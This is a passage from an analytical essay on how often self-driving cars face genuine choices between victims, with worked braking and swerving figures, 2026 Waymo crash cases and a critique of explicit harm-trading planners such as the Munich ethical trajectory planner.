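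At 50 km/h, the choice exists only if the person first appears within a strip of road 4.3 m long. At 30 km/h, the strip is 13 cm long and the window lasts about two hundredths of a second. A longer latency moves the strip farther from the car without changing its length, because it delays braking and steering equally. Poor grip lengthens the strip, because it increases the distance needed to stop more than the distance needed to swerve. On a road with half the grip, the window at 50 km/h lasts about 0.9 seconds.

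The likely harm also rises with speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking in lane anywhere inside the window hits the person at 30 km/h or less, which an adult would very probably survive. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the impact could be as fast as 81 km/h, which would probably be fatal.

These windows are slightly overestimated, because steering takes a moment to build up. They also leave little time to compare paths, since a system that checks its surroundings ten times a second would complete about three checks at 50 km/h. The system can start braking while it compares paths, though, which has no downside if braking turns out to be the better option.

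### The tunnel, the grandmother and the bus

In the tunnel case, a person appears in front of a car that is about to enter a tunnel. The car can run the person over or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill its passenger. This example is more realistic than most because the wall doesn't move, a detailed map would show it, and the car may well be able to detect whether it is carrying anyone.

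At 50 km/h, though, the risk of death is fairly small for either victim. A swerving car would hit the wall at about 38 km/h, and by Richards's figures a driver would very probably survive a frontal crash at that speed. Either choice would be likely to kill only if the car were going much faster, on a road where the person stays hidden until the last two seconds.

A well-designed car would have slowed down by then. *Trust and Cooperation* criticises a similar "Deadly Dilemma" for starting too late, when the car has already sensed the pedestrians and is going too fast to stop. A better model would include an "upstream decision point", where the road narrows and loses its shoulders. Slowing down there, a few seconds before the story begins, keeps a safe emergency stop possible. The tunnel case therefore usually fails the condition that no manoeuvre avoids all harm.

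The example of the child and the grandmother fails for a different reason. A car may be able to detect a person on each side, but it can't reliably tell how old they are, and the example depends on their ages. Without that information, the car has no basis for choosing between them, so it may as well brake in its lane and hit one of them at a lower speed.

Goodall adapted a third example from Gary Marcus. A self-driving car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car has three options:

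- veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone
- hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles
- try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back and causes a severe one if it doesn't

The bus has drifted so far that it probably won't swing back.

Here the car can't avoid the danger, and each of its several possible paths endangers its own passengers, so the condition that the paths injure different people is only partly met. Choosing between the head-on crash and the squeeze mostly means choosing between risks to the same passengers. For each path, Goodall would have the car multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which here doesn't require ranking lives. If the severe crash is twice as bad as the moderate one, squeezing past is worth trying only if the bus has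 a better than even chance of correcting its course. Goodall calls that a low-probability event, so by this calculation the car should take the head-on crash.

The people on the bus complicate this, because driving off the bridge would spare them any harm. Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus is empty, or carries one passenger or three, or children. Those are fair moral questions, but a car with only a second or two to react can't detect how many people are on an oncoming bus or whether they are children.

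### Himmelreich's argument about control

In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gave a general reason to doubt that cars will face trolley cases. As Keeling summarises it, a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face such a dilemma, because it can usually stop, and a car travelling fast enough to face one is unlikely to have enough control to decide who gets hurt.

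Himmelreich made the same point about faults. A breakdown serious enough to make a crash unavoidable may well disable the steering too. He called all this a tension rather than a proof, since it depends on engineering facts he couldn't settle. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* describes his view as a dissent in a debate where most writers assume the dilemmas will arise.

The numbers above largely support the first half of the argument. At 30 km/h, the distance at which a car can no longer stop is almost the same as the distance at which it can no longer steer clear. At 50 km/h, the car still covers the difference between the two distances in under a third of a second.

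A fast car approaching a person loses the ability to stop in time long before it loses the ability to steer past them. At 100 km/h, there is more than a second in which the car is too close to stop but can still steer past with its tyres working within their limits. Most pedestrians stay off fast roads, so the people at risk there would mostly be in other vehicles, but they can be victims too.

The argument also assumes that the danger comes from the car's own speed. When the danger comes from another vehicle, a slow car with no faults can have full control and still be unable to keep everyone safe.

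Cars with emergency systems that brake or steer when a human driver fails to act may be more likely than robotaxis to face a choice between victims. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford (Stanford CIS, 2015) hoped that such choices would be "remarkably rare", because careful driving either prevents these situations or leaves room to stop. It was less sure about emergency systems, which take over just before a crash. By then the driver has already chosen the speed and following distance, so the system cannot slow down or leave more room earlier.

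### Situations that could meet all five conditions

In *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car on an ordinary two-way road in an area with pedestrians. An oncoming human driver swerves into its lane. The self-driving car brakes, but a collision is inevitable. It can stay in its lane and crash head-on, swerve into the opposite lane and risk hitting another oncoming vehicle, or swerve towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian.

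These options endanger different people, and the car can distinguish a vehicle from a pedestrian. Whether it has time to swerve depends on how far away the other car is when it crosses the line. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, they approach each other at nearly 28 metres per second, and the self-driving car needs about 1.1 seconds to react and move 2 m sideways. It can therefore swerve in time only if the other car is at least about 30 m away when it crosses the line. At shorter distances, the self-driving car can only brake.

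The prediction of a head-on crash may be wrong, because the other driver could swing back at the last moment. A self-driving car that had mounted the pavement might then have killed someone, when staying in its lane would have hit nobody. If the self-driving car is empty, the case for staying in its lane is much stronger, because the only person in the crash may be the driver who caused it.

**Someone is ahead and a heavy vehicle is close behind.** The car can shift harm without steering, by changing how hard it brakes. Suppose the car and a truck behind it are both doing 50 km/h, and the truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the truck has to be about 28 m back to avoid hitting it, a two-second gap that many drivers don't leave. If the person is 30 m ahead and the car uses all of that distance to stop, a gap of 14 m is enough.

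Early detection therefore often removes the problem. When it doesn't, braking harder lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises the risk to the people in the car. This is probably the most common of these situations, and usually the easiest to judge, unless the vehicle behind is a motorcycle.

**An obstacle suddenly appears beside an occupied lane or pavement.** This is the situation in the table, and in town the obstacle would have to appear within a very short stretch of road. If the obstacle were a fallen load instead of a person, the car would have to trade off injuries to its passengers against injuries to a cyclist alongside, which would require information about how solid the load is.

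**The brakes fail.** This is in many ways the clearest case, which may be why the Moral Machine's illustrated example used it. Without brakes, the window opens as soon as the car detects the danger. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards people 50 m away could still steer past them for about 2.7 seconds.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, dismisses the scenario in *Yikes*. He says their brakes will never fail completely, because the cars commonly have two redundant braking systems, test them at every use and go in for repair at the first sign of trouble. Redundancy does make two independent failures extremely unlikely, but "never" is too strong because a single software or power fault could affect both systems. Ice also makes both systems ineffective, but it takes away most of the steering too, so the car has little choice about where to go.

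Some examples that philosophers construct for cars are less realistic than these. In one of Keeling's, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and deflect the skid. Keeling uses the case to argue that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. The case is unrealistic because the car's system would have to predict where a sliding body and motorcycle would end up after a second collision.

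### Crashes in 2026

The strongest real candidate for such a choice is a crash on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles in late July 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo said a car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. A woman was critically injured, and four other people complained of pain.

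This crash looks like Robinson and colleagues' scenario, but the public record doesn't show whether the Waymo had a choice between victims. Neither Waymo nor the police gave the speeds, how long the other car was in the Waymo's lane, what the Waymo did, or whether anyone was on the pavement beside it. If the other car crossed the line less than about 1.1 seconds before the impact, the Waymo had no time to move out of the way, and so no choice of victim. If the Waymo had two seconds and a pedestrian was beside it, it may have faced such a choice.

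A man died in Dallas that August after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo travelling the other way. He had been crossing Maple Avenue at night, away from a crosswalk. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that the Waymo was empty and had slowed to try to avoid a collision, and that the man hit its left rear.

Templeton (2026), in *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, reports that the Waymo was doing 24 mph when it detected the man entering the far side of the road about 150 feet away. It slowed in case he crossed into its lane. The SUV, doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, threw him about 30 feet. The Waymo was down to 5 mph when he hit it. Templeton thinks the low-speed contact with the Waymo is unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries.

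If the man left the SUV at roughly its speed, he reached the Waymo in about 0.6 seconds. That is about half the time a car needs to react and move 2 m sideways, and other traffic blocked a swerve. There was also no second victim to weigh against him. Templeton points out that the Waymo could have stopped much earlier or, in theory, sped up and got past. A car at 24 mph can stop within 28 feet of applying its brakes. Neither option would obviously have hurt anyone, but there was no good reason to take either until it was too late. Pedestrians often step into the far side of a road without getting hit, and a sudden stop would have been somewhat risky with vehicles behind.

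Dallas was therefore a problem of prediction, and so was the Cruise crash in San Francisco.

Milder cases have involved traffic from behind. In Denver on August 27, a driver hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into the back of an empty Waymo. The company said the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian, and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports no serious injuries. The Waymo had already stopped, so it wasn't choosing between the pedestrian's safety and anyone else's when it was hit.

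A fatal crash that Templeton describes comes closer to a choice between victims. A Waymo turning into a driveway slowed sharply because pedestrians were there. A motorcyclist who was following too closely hit the back of the car, fell into the next lane and died when another driver struck him. The car's braking protected the pedestrians but endangered the motorcyclist. Templeton suggests that the car could have given up the turn and accelerated along the road, probably harming nobody. If that is right, the first condition was not met, and a system that considered only how hard to brake would have missed the best option.

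### How often it happens

No published study appears to count choices between victims. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* noted a "dearth of statistics" on fatal dilemmas years ago and guessed that they were uncommon. The figures cited since then are mostly assumptions. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* starts from an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At a rate of one trolley case per 12 billion miles, which nobody has measured, there would be about 1,000 a year.

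Robotaxis haven't driven enough miles to test a rate that low. The expected number of such cases in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026 is about 0.02. Even if a review of all those miles found no choice between victims, it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 90 million miles. That rate would still mean more than 100,000 cases a year worldwide.

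Waymo's injury rate gives a different kind of upper limit on how often its cars face choices between victims. In such a choice, every manoeuvre is likely to injure someone, so nearly all of these cases should be among Waymo's injury crashes, of which there had been about 180 by the end of June. The company could use its video and planner logs to check each crash against the five conditions. Other companies' figures would be harder to interpret because, as IIHS notes, there is no national requirement to report miles driven.

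Outside researchers have much less information. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, classified 970 reports of self-driving car crashes in California. The largest group, at 27%, was rear-end crashes in which the self-driving car had stopped, a situation that normally leaves it no choice to make. Conflicts at intersections made up 19% and lane changes or merges 16%. The reports described the broad type of crash well, with an average score of 0.97 for such context, but scored only 0.48 for details of how the road users interacted. A researcher would need those details, including who was standing beside the car and which paths were open, to recognise a choice between victims.

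Crash databases built for research may be more useful. *Criticality Analysis within GIDAS*, from Germany's VVM Project, checked 12,997 urban crashes for 166 circumstances associated with greater danger. Researchers could search a database like this for crashes where braking was too late, a swerve was possible and someone was in the path of the swerve. They would still be studying human drivers, who often create emergencies that an attentive system would avoid.

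Simulations can show how many collisions are unavoidable, but only under the conditions their designers choose. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used language models to generate traffic situations that would make a simulated car crash. It counted a crash as avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. On average, 60% of the crashes were avoidable. The figure was 40% in one setup and 80% in another that used a different policy for the car's speed, which suggests that driving policy strongly affects how often crashes are unavoidable.

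The remaining 40% isn't an estimate for real roads, since the software was designed to cause crashes. It probably also includes some avoidable crashes. Five metres is wider than a traffic lane, so a car with one empty lane beside it could fail the test. Ghazal and colleagues didn't examine whether different manoeuvres would have injured different people.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how suddenly a hazard has to appear in town. The researchers edited real driving scenes to add a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at the point the vehicle would reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. The vehicles were doing between 5 and 40 km/h. The researchers then gave the scenes to six AI driving models and compared each model's planned path with its plan for the unedited scene.

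Immediate braking with deceleration a can stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle τ seconds ahead if its speed is below 2aτ. At 8 m/s², that limit is 29 km/h for an obstacle half a second ahead and 58 km/h for one a second ahead. The second limit is well above any speed in the benchmark, so braking there fails to prevent a collision only when the hazard is half a second away. Adding a latency of 0.3 seconds lowers the one-second limit to 40 km/h, which still just covers the benchmark's full speed range.

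We can't tell from that how often people appear half a second ahead of a car, because the researchers put them there. The researchers also weren't trying to create choices between victims. They added one hazard to each scene, so even when braking couldn't prevent a collision, there was usually no obvious second victim.

The models did poorly even when they had plenty of time to react. In the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 planned an unsafe path 62% of the time. The two Alpamayo models often identified the pedestrians in their written reasoning but didn't act on this. Excluding scenes where braking couldn't have prevented a collision barely changed how much the models' reactions improved safety. Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly gave another model, ReCogDrive, extra training on edited scenes, and it learned to brake hard with little effect on its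 ordinary driving.

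## How explicit rules for trading off harm work

An explicit rule for trading off harm needs a numerical estimate of the harm each path would cause each person, and a method for choosing a path from those estimates. Researchers have built planners that have both, but have tested them only in simulation. In those tests, the results depended heavily on what the rule compared.

Suppose a car can take only two paths. Path A exposes a pedestrian to a risk of 0.06 and a cyclist to none. Path B exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.03 and the cyclist to 0.04. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so risk is too.

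| What the rule compares | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.07 | A |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.06 | 0.04 | B |
| Gap between the two people's risks | 0.06 | 0.01 | B |
| Total risk, with the cyclist's risk halved for running a red light | 0.06 | 0.05 | B |

The utilitarian rule minimises total risk, and here it puts all the risk on the pedestrian because the total is slightly smaller that way. Protecting the worst-off person means minimising the highest individual risk, whatever this does to the total. Equalising risk gives the same answer as protecting the worst-off in this example, but it would be a bad rule by itself, since it prefers two people at a risk of 0.5 to one person at 0.1 and another at zero. A responsibility rule discounts the risk to whoever created the danger. In this example, discounting the cyclist's risk by more than 25% changes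 the choice to B.

A planner can also cap the risk to any one person and reject every path above the cap if a better one exists. A cap of 0.05 would rule out path A before the planner compared the paths.

### Fixed priorities and the Mercedes-Benz remark

Some rules rank what the car should protect, without adding up harms. The least controversial puts people before property. Taken literally, though, it would require a car to wreck a shop front to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise. It also doesn't determine which path to take in the example above, where both paths endanger only people.

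Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, argue that developers should settle such priorities while designing the car instead of leaving it to solve dilemmas on the road. In one of their examples, a car has to choose between an evasive manoeuvre that might hit a pet and one that might damage the car. They would also specify when the car should hand the decision to someone else, although there is no time to do this in the last second before a crash.

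Putting the car's occupants first is much more contentious. In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told Car and Driver at the Paris Auto Show that a car sure of saving one person should "save the one in the car". Roy (2016), in *Autonomous Cars Don’t Have a ‘Trolley Problem’ Problem*, reports that the parent company, Daimler, soon retreated from the remark in a statement. Roy thought von Hugo was right, because nobody would buy a luxury car that might sacrifice them.

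Von Hugo argued that a car should save its own occupants first because it can predict what will happen to them better than what will happen to anyone else, and it should choose the rescue it is sure of. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the alternative is driving off a bridge. But because a car protects its occupants so well, a strict occupants-first rule would expose a pedestrian to a large risk to spare a passenger a small one.

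### A planner that combines several rules

The best-known attempt to turn such principles into working software comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023, combined four of them in one cost function and added a cap on risk. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives more detail. The planner works like this:

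1. It generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different final speeds.
2. For each path, it estimates the probability of hitting each road user. A neural network predicts where everyone else will go, as a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. The planner adds up the part of that spread that the car's body would overlap.
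3. It estimates how badly each collision would hurt the people on each side.
4. It multiplies probability by harm at every moment and takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk.
5. It sorts the paths into those the car can't physically follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. Only the best available group goes forward.
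6. It scores the remaining paths. If any valid path exists, the score includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise only risk counts.
7. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and a tenth of a second later the planner begins again.

The harm estimate starts with the change in velocity that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

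Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner then converts the change into harm:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury. The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The calculation does not include age, sex or property damage.

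In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked more harmful than impacts on the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat is often empty. Geisslinger had to correct for this, or the planner would have given less weight to protecting front-seat passengers than to protecting drivers.

For n road users, the risk part of the cost function is

J = w_B·(average risk) + w_E·(average gap between pairs) + w_M·(worst harm)^γ − (w_B/n)·Σ r_i·R_i

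The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much the total, equality and the worst-off count. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, makes the worst-harm term comparable with the others. R_i is the risk to person i, and r_i is that person's share of responsibility for it, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

The third term differs from the worst-off rule in the table above because it depends on the severity of the worst possible injury, regardless of how likely it is. If a collision would cause the pedestrian a harm of 0.3 and the cyclist a harm of 0.5, this term favours path A, which can't hit the cyclist, even though the highest risk to any one person is lower on path B. Two planners that both "protect the worst-off" can therefore choose different paths.

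Geisslinger used the average weights from a survey of 247 people: 0.53 for the total, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Suppose nobody is at fault and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, so that term can be left out. Counting only the pedestrian and the cyclist, path A then scores 0.023 and path B scores 0.020. The planner picks B because its score is lower, even though the total has more than four times the weight of equality. In this example, the planner picks B whenever the equality weight is more than a tenth of the weight on the total.

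### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. The dissertation repeated the tests with the survey weights and added up the harm from every simulated crash:

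| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

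Taking risk into account at all nearly halved total harm, and the selfish planner achieved almost the same total as the one that combined principles. The ethical weights mainly changed who got hurt. With the combined planner, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 56% lower than with the selfish planner, while harm to people in the car was about 6% higher. That is a good trade for society, and passengers who expect their car to protect them lose only a little protection.

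Minimising the total alone did about as well as the combination, including for pedestrians and cyclists, which weakens the case for the more complicated formula, at least on average. Considering only the worst possible harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk, probably because the planner avoided severe but very unlikely collisions and accepted likelier ones instead.

Capping risk changed total harm more than choosing between selfish and ethical weights did. With a maximum acceptable risk of 0.00001, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. In one of the dissertation's examples, a cap a hundred times stricter makes the car stay behind a slow scooter instead of overtaking it into oncoming traffic. A cap therefore reduces harm at least partly through ordinary caution, well before anyone has to choose between victims.

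These results come from a simulator in which other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, so a vehicle may slowly drive into the back of it when a real driver would have braked. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility rule. The planner allowed for errors in predicting movement but not for errors in detecting people or locating the car.

Geisslinger had not run the planner in a real vehicle. On one core of a laptop processor, the prototype took about 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and work out where they could legally go. That alone is longer than the 100 milliseconds between plans, though faster code and parallel computing should solve this. Nearly all the added computation went into estimating risk, and the ethical scoring took almost no time.

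### The published critique

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair criticised the planner. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

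The planner's use of John Rawls's philosophy illustrates the first problem. Rawls argued for arranging a society's basic institutions so that its worst-off members do as well as possible. The planner applies this idea ten times a second to whoever is near the car, and to the severity of a possible injury regardless of its likelihood. A person who accepts Rawls's view of taxation or schooling has no obvious reason to accept this use of it.

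Geisslinger answers the second problem by arguing that the principles are supposed to disagree. The dissertation gives three invented cases in which one principle leads to a strange choice and the others correct it. In one case, the first option is certain to injure two people, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, while the second gives each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The worst-harm rule favours the first option. Total risk and equality favour the second, which Geisslinger thinks many people would find more intuitive.

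But the combined formula doesn't correct this case. For any permitted value of γ, the survey weights give the first option a total of at most 0.51 and the second a total of 0.615. The planner picks the lower total, so it makes the choice that the case was meant to warn against. That choice may even be better, since many people would rather have a moderate injury for certain than a 50% chance of the worst one. Still, a weighted sum of the principles doesn't necessarily succeed just because each one fails alone.

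Both sides agree that engineers shouldn't set the weights alone. Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of Paulo and Kirchmair's later book, quotes the two as telling readers that "we the people have to decide who to save".

### Minimising injuries when two cars collide

Another type of planner is designed to reduce the harm from a crash in the last second before it happens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, trained a neural network on 5,942 American crashes to predict how badly a driver would be hurt. Their planner predicts the injury from each possible combination of braking, accelerating and steering, and picks the one with the least severe predicted injury.

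They tested the planner on reconstructions of 200 real two-car crashes. When it took over one car half a second before impact, it reduced the driver's injury score by a median of 29.4% compared with the human's driving. When both cars ran the software and exchanged information, they avoided more than half of the crashes.

The planner turned some head-on crashes into glancing side impacts and moved the point of contact away from the driver. Both tactics rely on familiar crash physics, but nobody had written them into the planner as rules. A side impact can do less harm than a head-on crash if the change in velocity is much smaller, so Davnall's warning about side impacts doesn't settle these cases.

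Emergency braking alone did worse than the injury planner, which is evidence against a strict braking-first design when the other party is a car. But one of the researchers' detailed cases suggests that braking provides most of the benefit. The human driver's car changed velocity by 5.07 m/s. Braking alone reduced this to 3.96 m/s, and braking with steering to 3.56 m/s, so braking accounted for almost three quarters of the improvement that one car could achieve. The figure fell to 1.06 m/s only when the software controlled both cars.

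In some crashes, lowering one driver's injury score raised the other's. In one case, a planner that accounted only for its own driver lowered that driver's score by 22.1% and raised the other's by 19.6%. The other driver had caused the crash by rushing through the intersection while distracted. In another case, the software minimised the drivers' combined score, which fell by 40.6%, but one driver's score rose by 23.1%.

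Wang and colleagues modelled only drivers. They describe a hypothetical scene in which a selfish version of their planner would turn into pedestrians or cyclists, because hitting them would not injure anyone in the car. They also warn that their results may be too optimistic, because the same network both chose each manoeuvre and estimated its benefit. That network put 82% of drivers in the correct one of four injury levels, so a planner that looks for the lowest predicted injury will sometimes choose a manoeuvre only because the network underestimated the injury it would cause.

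### Risk from other people's point of view

The most recent work is about whose estimate of risk a planner should use. A car may have its next move planned while the driver beside it, who has it in a blind spot, has no idea what it is about to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners. The first minimised the car's own estimate of risk, the second minimised the risk as other road users would estimate it, and the third, which they call collective, minimised the average of the two.

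In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner reduced other road users' risk by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the selfish one, while the car's own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a T-junction, for example, the selfish car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car waited. Considering only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it put the car in considerable danger for little extra benefit.

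These percentages describe the planner's own risk scores, not injuries. More than three quarters of the scenarios were variations on one T-junction, and the other vehicles again followed fixed paths. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand, because methods for estimating it barely exist yet. The experiment shows that such estimates would be useful if a car could make them.

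They object that the Munich planner ignores differences between road users in both uncertainty and severity. The objection about uncertainty is fair, but the one about severity seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values for the same collision.

A companion paper, *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), improves the risk estimates. Its method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles for the front, middle and rear, and assigns a severity to each possible pair of colliding circles. A car's front hitting another car's door can then count as worse than a bump from behind. Because the circles are slightly larger than the vehicles, the method overstates the chance of a collision instead of understating it. The researchers say it runs fast enough for real-time planning, and they have released their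 code. The method estimates severity better but does not determine how to share the risk.

### The cyclist with a helmet

A well-known objection to minimising harm involves two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose the car must hit one of them, and the harm would be 0.4 with the helmet and 0.5 without. Minimising total harm, protecting the worst-off and equalising risk all favour hitting the cyclist with the helmet. Equalising risk does so because the gap in harm between the two cyclists would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. Combining the three principles therefore still gives the wrong answer.

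Such a rule should have only a tiny effect on helmet use, though some people worry that it would discourage cyclists from wearing them. If a helmet reduces harm by 0.1 in every crash, it prevents 100 units of harm in 1,000 crashes. If the rule causes one extra crash for the wearer over the same period, it adds 0.4 units, so a cyclist who understood this would still wear the helmet.

The unfairness is harder to dismiss. The cyclist has taken a precaution that endangers nobody, and the car shifts risk onto them because of it. The Munich formula doesn't distinguish this kind of protection from that of a heavy SUV, which it also treats as less harmful to hit because the occupants' velocity changes less. But the SUV's extra mass increases the danger to everyone it collides with, so giving its occupants a larger share of the risk seems more reasonable.

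Defenders can leave helmets out of the harm estimate. The Munich planner does this by sorting everyone into protected and unprotected road users, and Geisslinger and colleagues say the coarseness of their harm model is partly deliberate. Leaving helmets out makes the estimate less accurate and so slightly increases total harm. Most people would probably accept that, but it means giving up strict harm minimisation.

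### Harm estimates that include age

Age is harder to leave out because it affects how badly people are hurt. The occupant's age and sex are two of the nine inputs to Wang and colleagues' injury model. If a planner used such a model for everyone and minimised total injury, it would tend to steer away from frail older people and towards sturdy younger ones, which is the opposite of what most Moral Machine visitors wanted. A planner that minimised years of life lost instead could reverse that choice, so a rule to minimise harm also has to define what counts as harm.

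Excluding age also has a drawback: a formula based on the average pedestrian understates the danger to an 80-year-old, so the car will leave that person with more risk than it calculates. Defenders of excluding age can reply that a known error in a formula applied to everyone is easier to justify than a guess about one person's age.

### Blame

Under the responsibility rule, the planner must determine fault within a fraction of a second. In the Munich design, a person is responsible for a collision if it would happen outside the area they could legally reach. Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, might have counted as responsible under such a test, and so might a child who runs out between parked cars. The planner doesn't take age into account, so it couldn't make an exception for the child.

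Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner couldn't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life, but argue that software will never have complete information and that engineers shouldn't leave ethics out for that reason. They hope the rule would discourage people who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of them. They leave the size of the discount to future research.

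A small error in the formula could also make it favor endangering the responsible person, rather than just giving their risk less weight. As printed in the 2022 preprint, the formula divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.5, raising the responsible person's risk would lower that part of the cost. The dissertation warns of this danger and divides both.

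### Small errors and uninvolved people

The rules also differ in how easily an error in a risk estimate changes the choice. In the example at the start of this section, minimising the total picks A because the cyclist's risk on path B is 0.04. If the true figure were just under 0.03, this rule would pick B. The rule that minimises the highest individual risk would keep choosing B until the cyclist's risk rose above 0.06. In some cases, a rule that ignores some of the numbers is less sensitive to errors in them.

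Oddly, people whom neither path endangers can also affect the result. With the survey weights, the combined formula picked path B when it counted only the pedestrian and the cyclist. Adding one person at zero risk, such as a passenger in the car, changes the costs to 0.0154 for A and 0.0156 for B, so the car picks A. The addition makes B look less equal than before because B leaves two people worse off than the passenger, while A leaves only one.

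The total harm is nearly the same on both paths, but the pedestrian's risk is twice as high on path A as on path B. The car's choice depended on whether it counted a passenger who was never in danger, which would be hard to explain to an injured pedestrian.

### Company cars and learned planners

No company is publicly known to use such a rule in its cars. Von Hugo expressed a preference but did not describe an actual product. Geisslinger doubts that regulators could force companies to adopt a particular algorithm, and suggests that regulators require disclosure or set tests instead. Full disclosure could reveal trade secrets, so companies might publish the values they aimed for and keep the code private.

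Disclosure works only if people can understand the software, and Geisslinger considers neural networks unsuitable for disclosure. An end-to-end network may have no equality weight to publish, but its developers can still train it with a stated rule by penalising paths that the rule scores badly. The network then learns to follow the rule in scenes like those it trained on, but it may not do so in others. The Alpamayo models often didn't act on their own written reasoning, so a network that can state the rule may still not follow it.

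A developer can constrain a learned planner more tightly by having it propose several paths and letting separate software choose among them. The Munich planner already generates paths before scoring them, so its scoring stage could in principle take a network's proposals. The rule would then control the final choice, but only among the paths the network proposed. The separate software would also need its own estimate of each person's risk, which would leave out the cyclist if the software failed to detect them.

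Planners with explicit rules also depend on machine learning. The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict movement, and Wang and colleagues use one to predict injuries. Wang and colleagues can't fully explain their network's behavior, such as why it treats a particular collision angle as especially dangerous. If the weights a planner uses to compare harms are published, the public can see how it compares its estimates of harm, but not where those estimates come from.

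Tests can cover both kinds of software because they measure only how the car drives. Most scenes would reveal little, since Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually chose almost the same path. But in some scenarios, the paths preferred under different principles were more than 10 m apart on average after two seconds, and a regulator could build tests from these. To check whether a network had learned to steer towards people wearing helmets, the regulator would have to run the same scene twice, once with the helmet and once without.

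## Whether choices about harm remain if such dilemmas are rare

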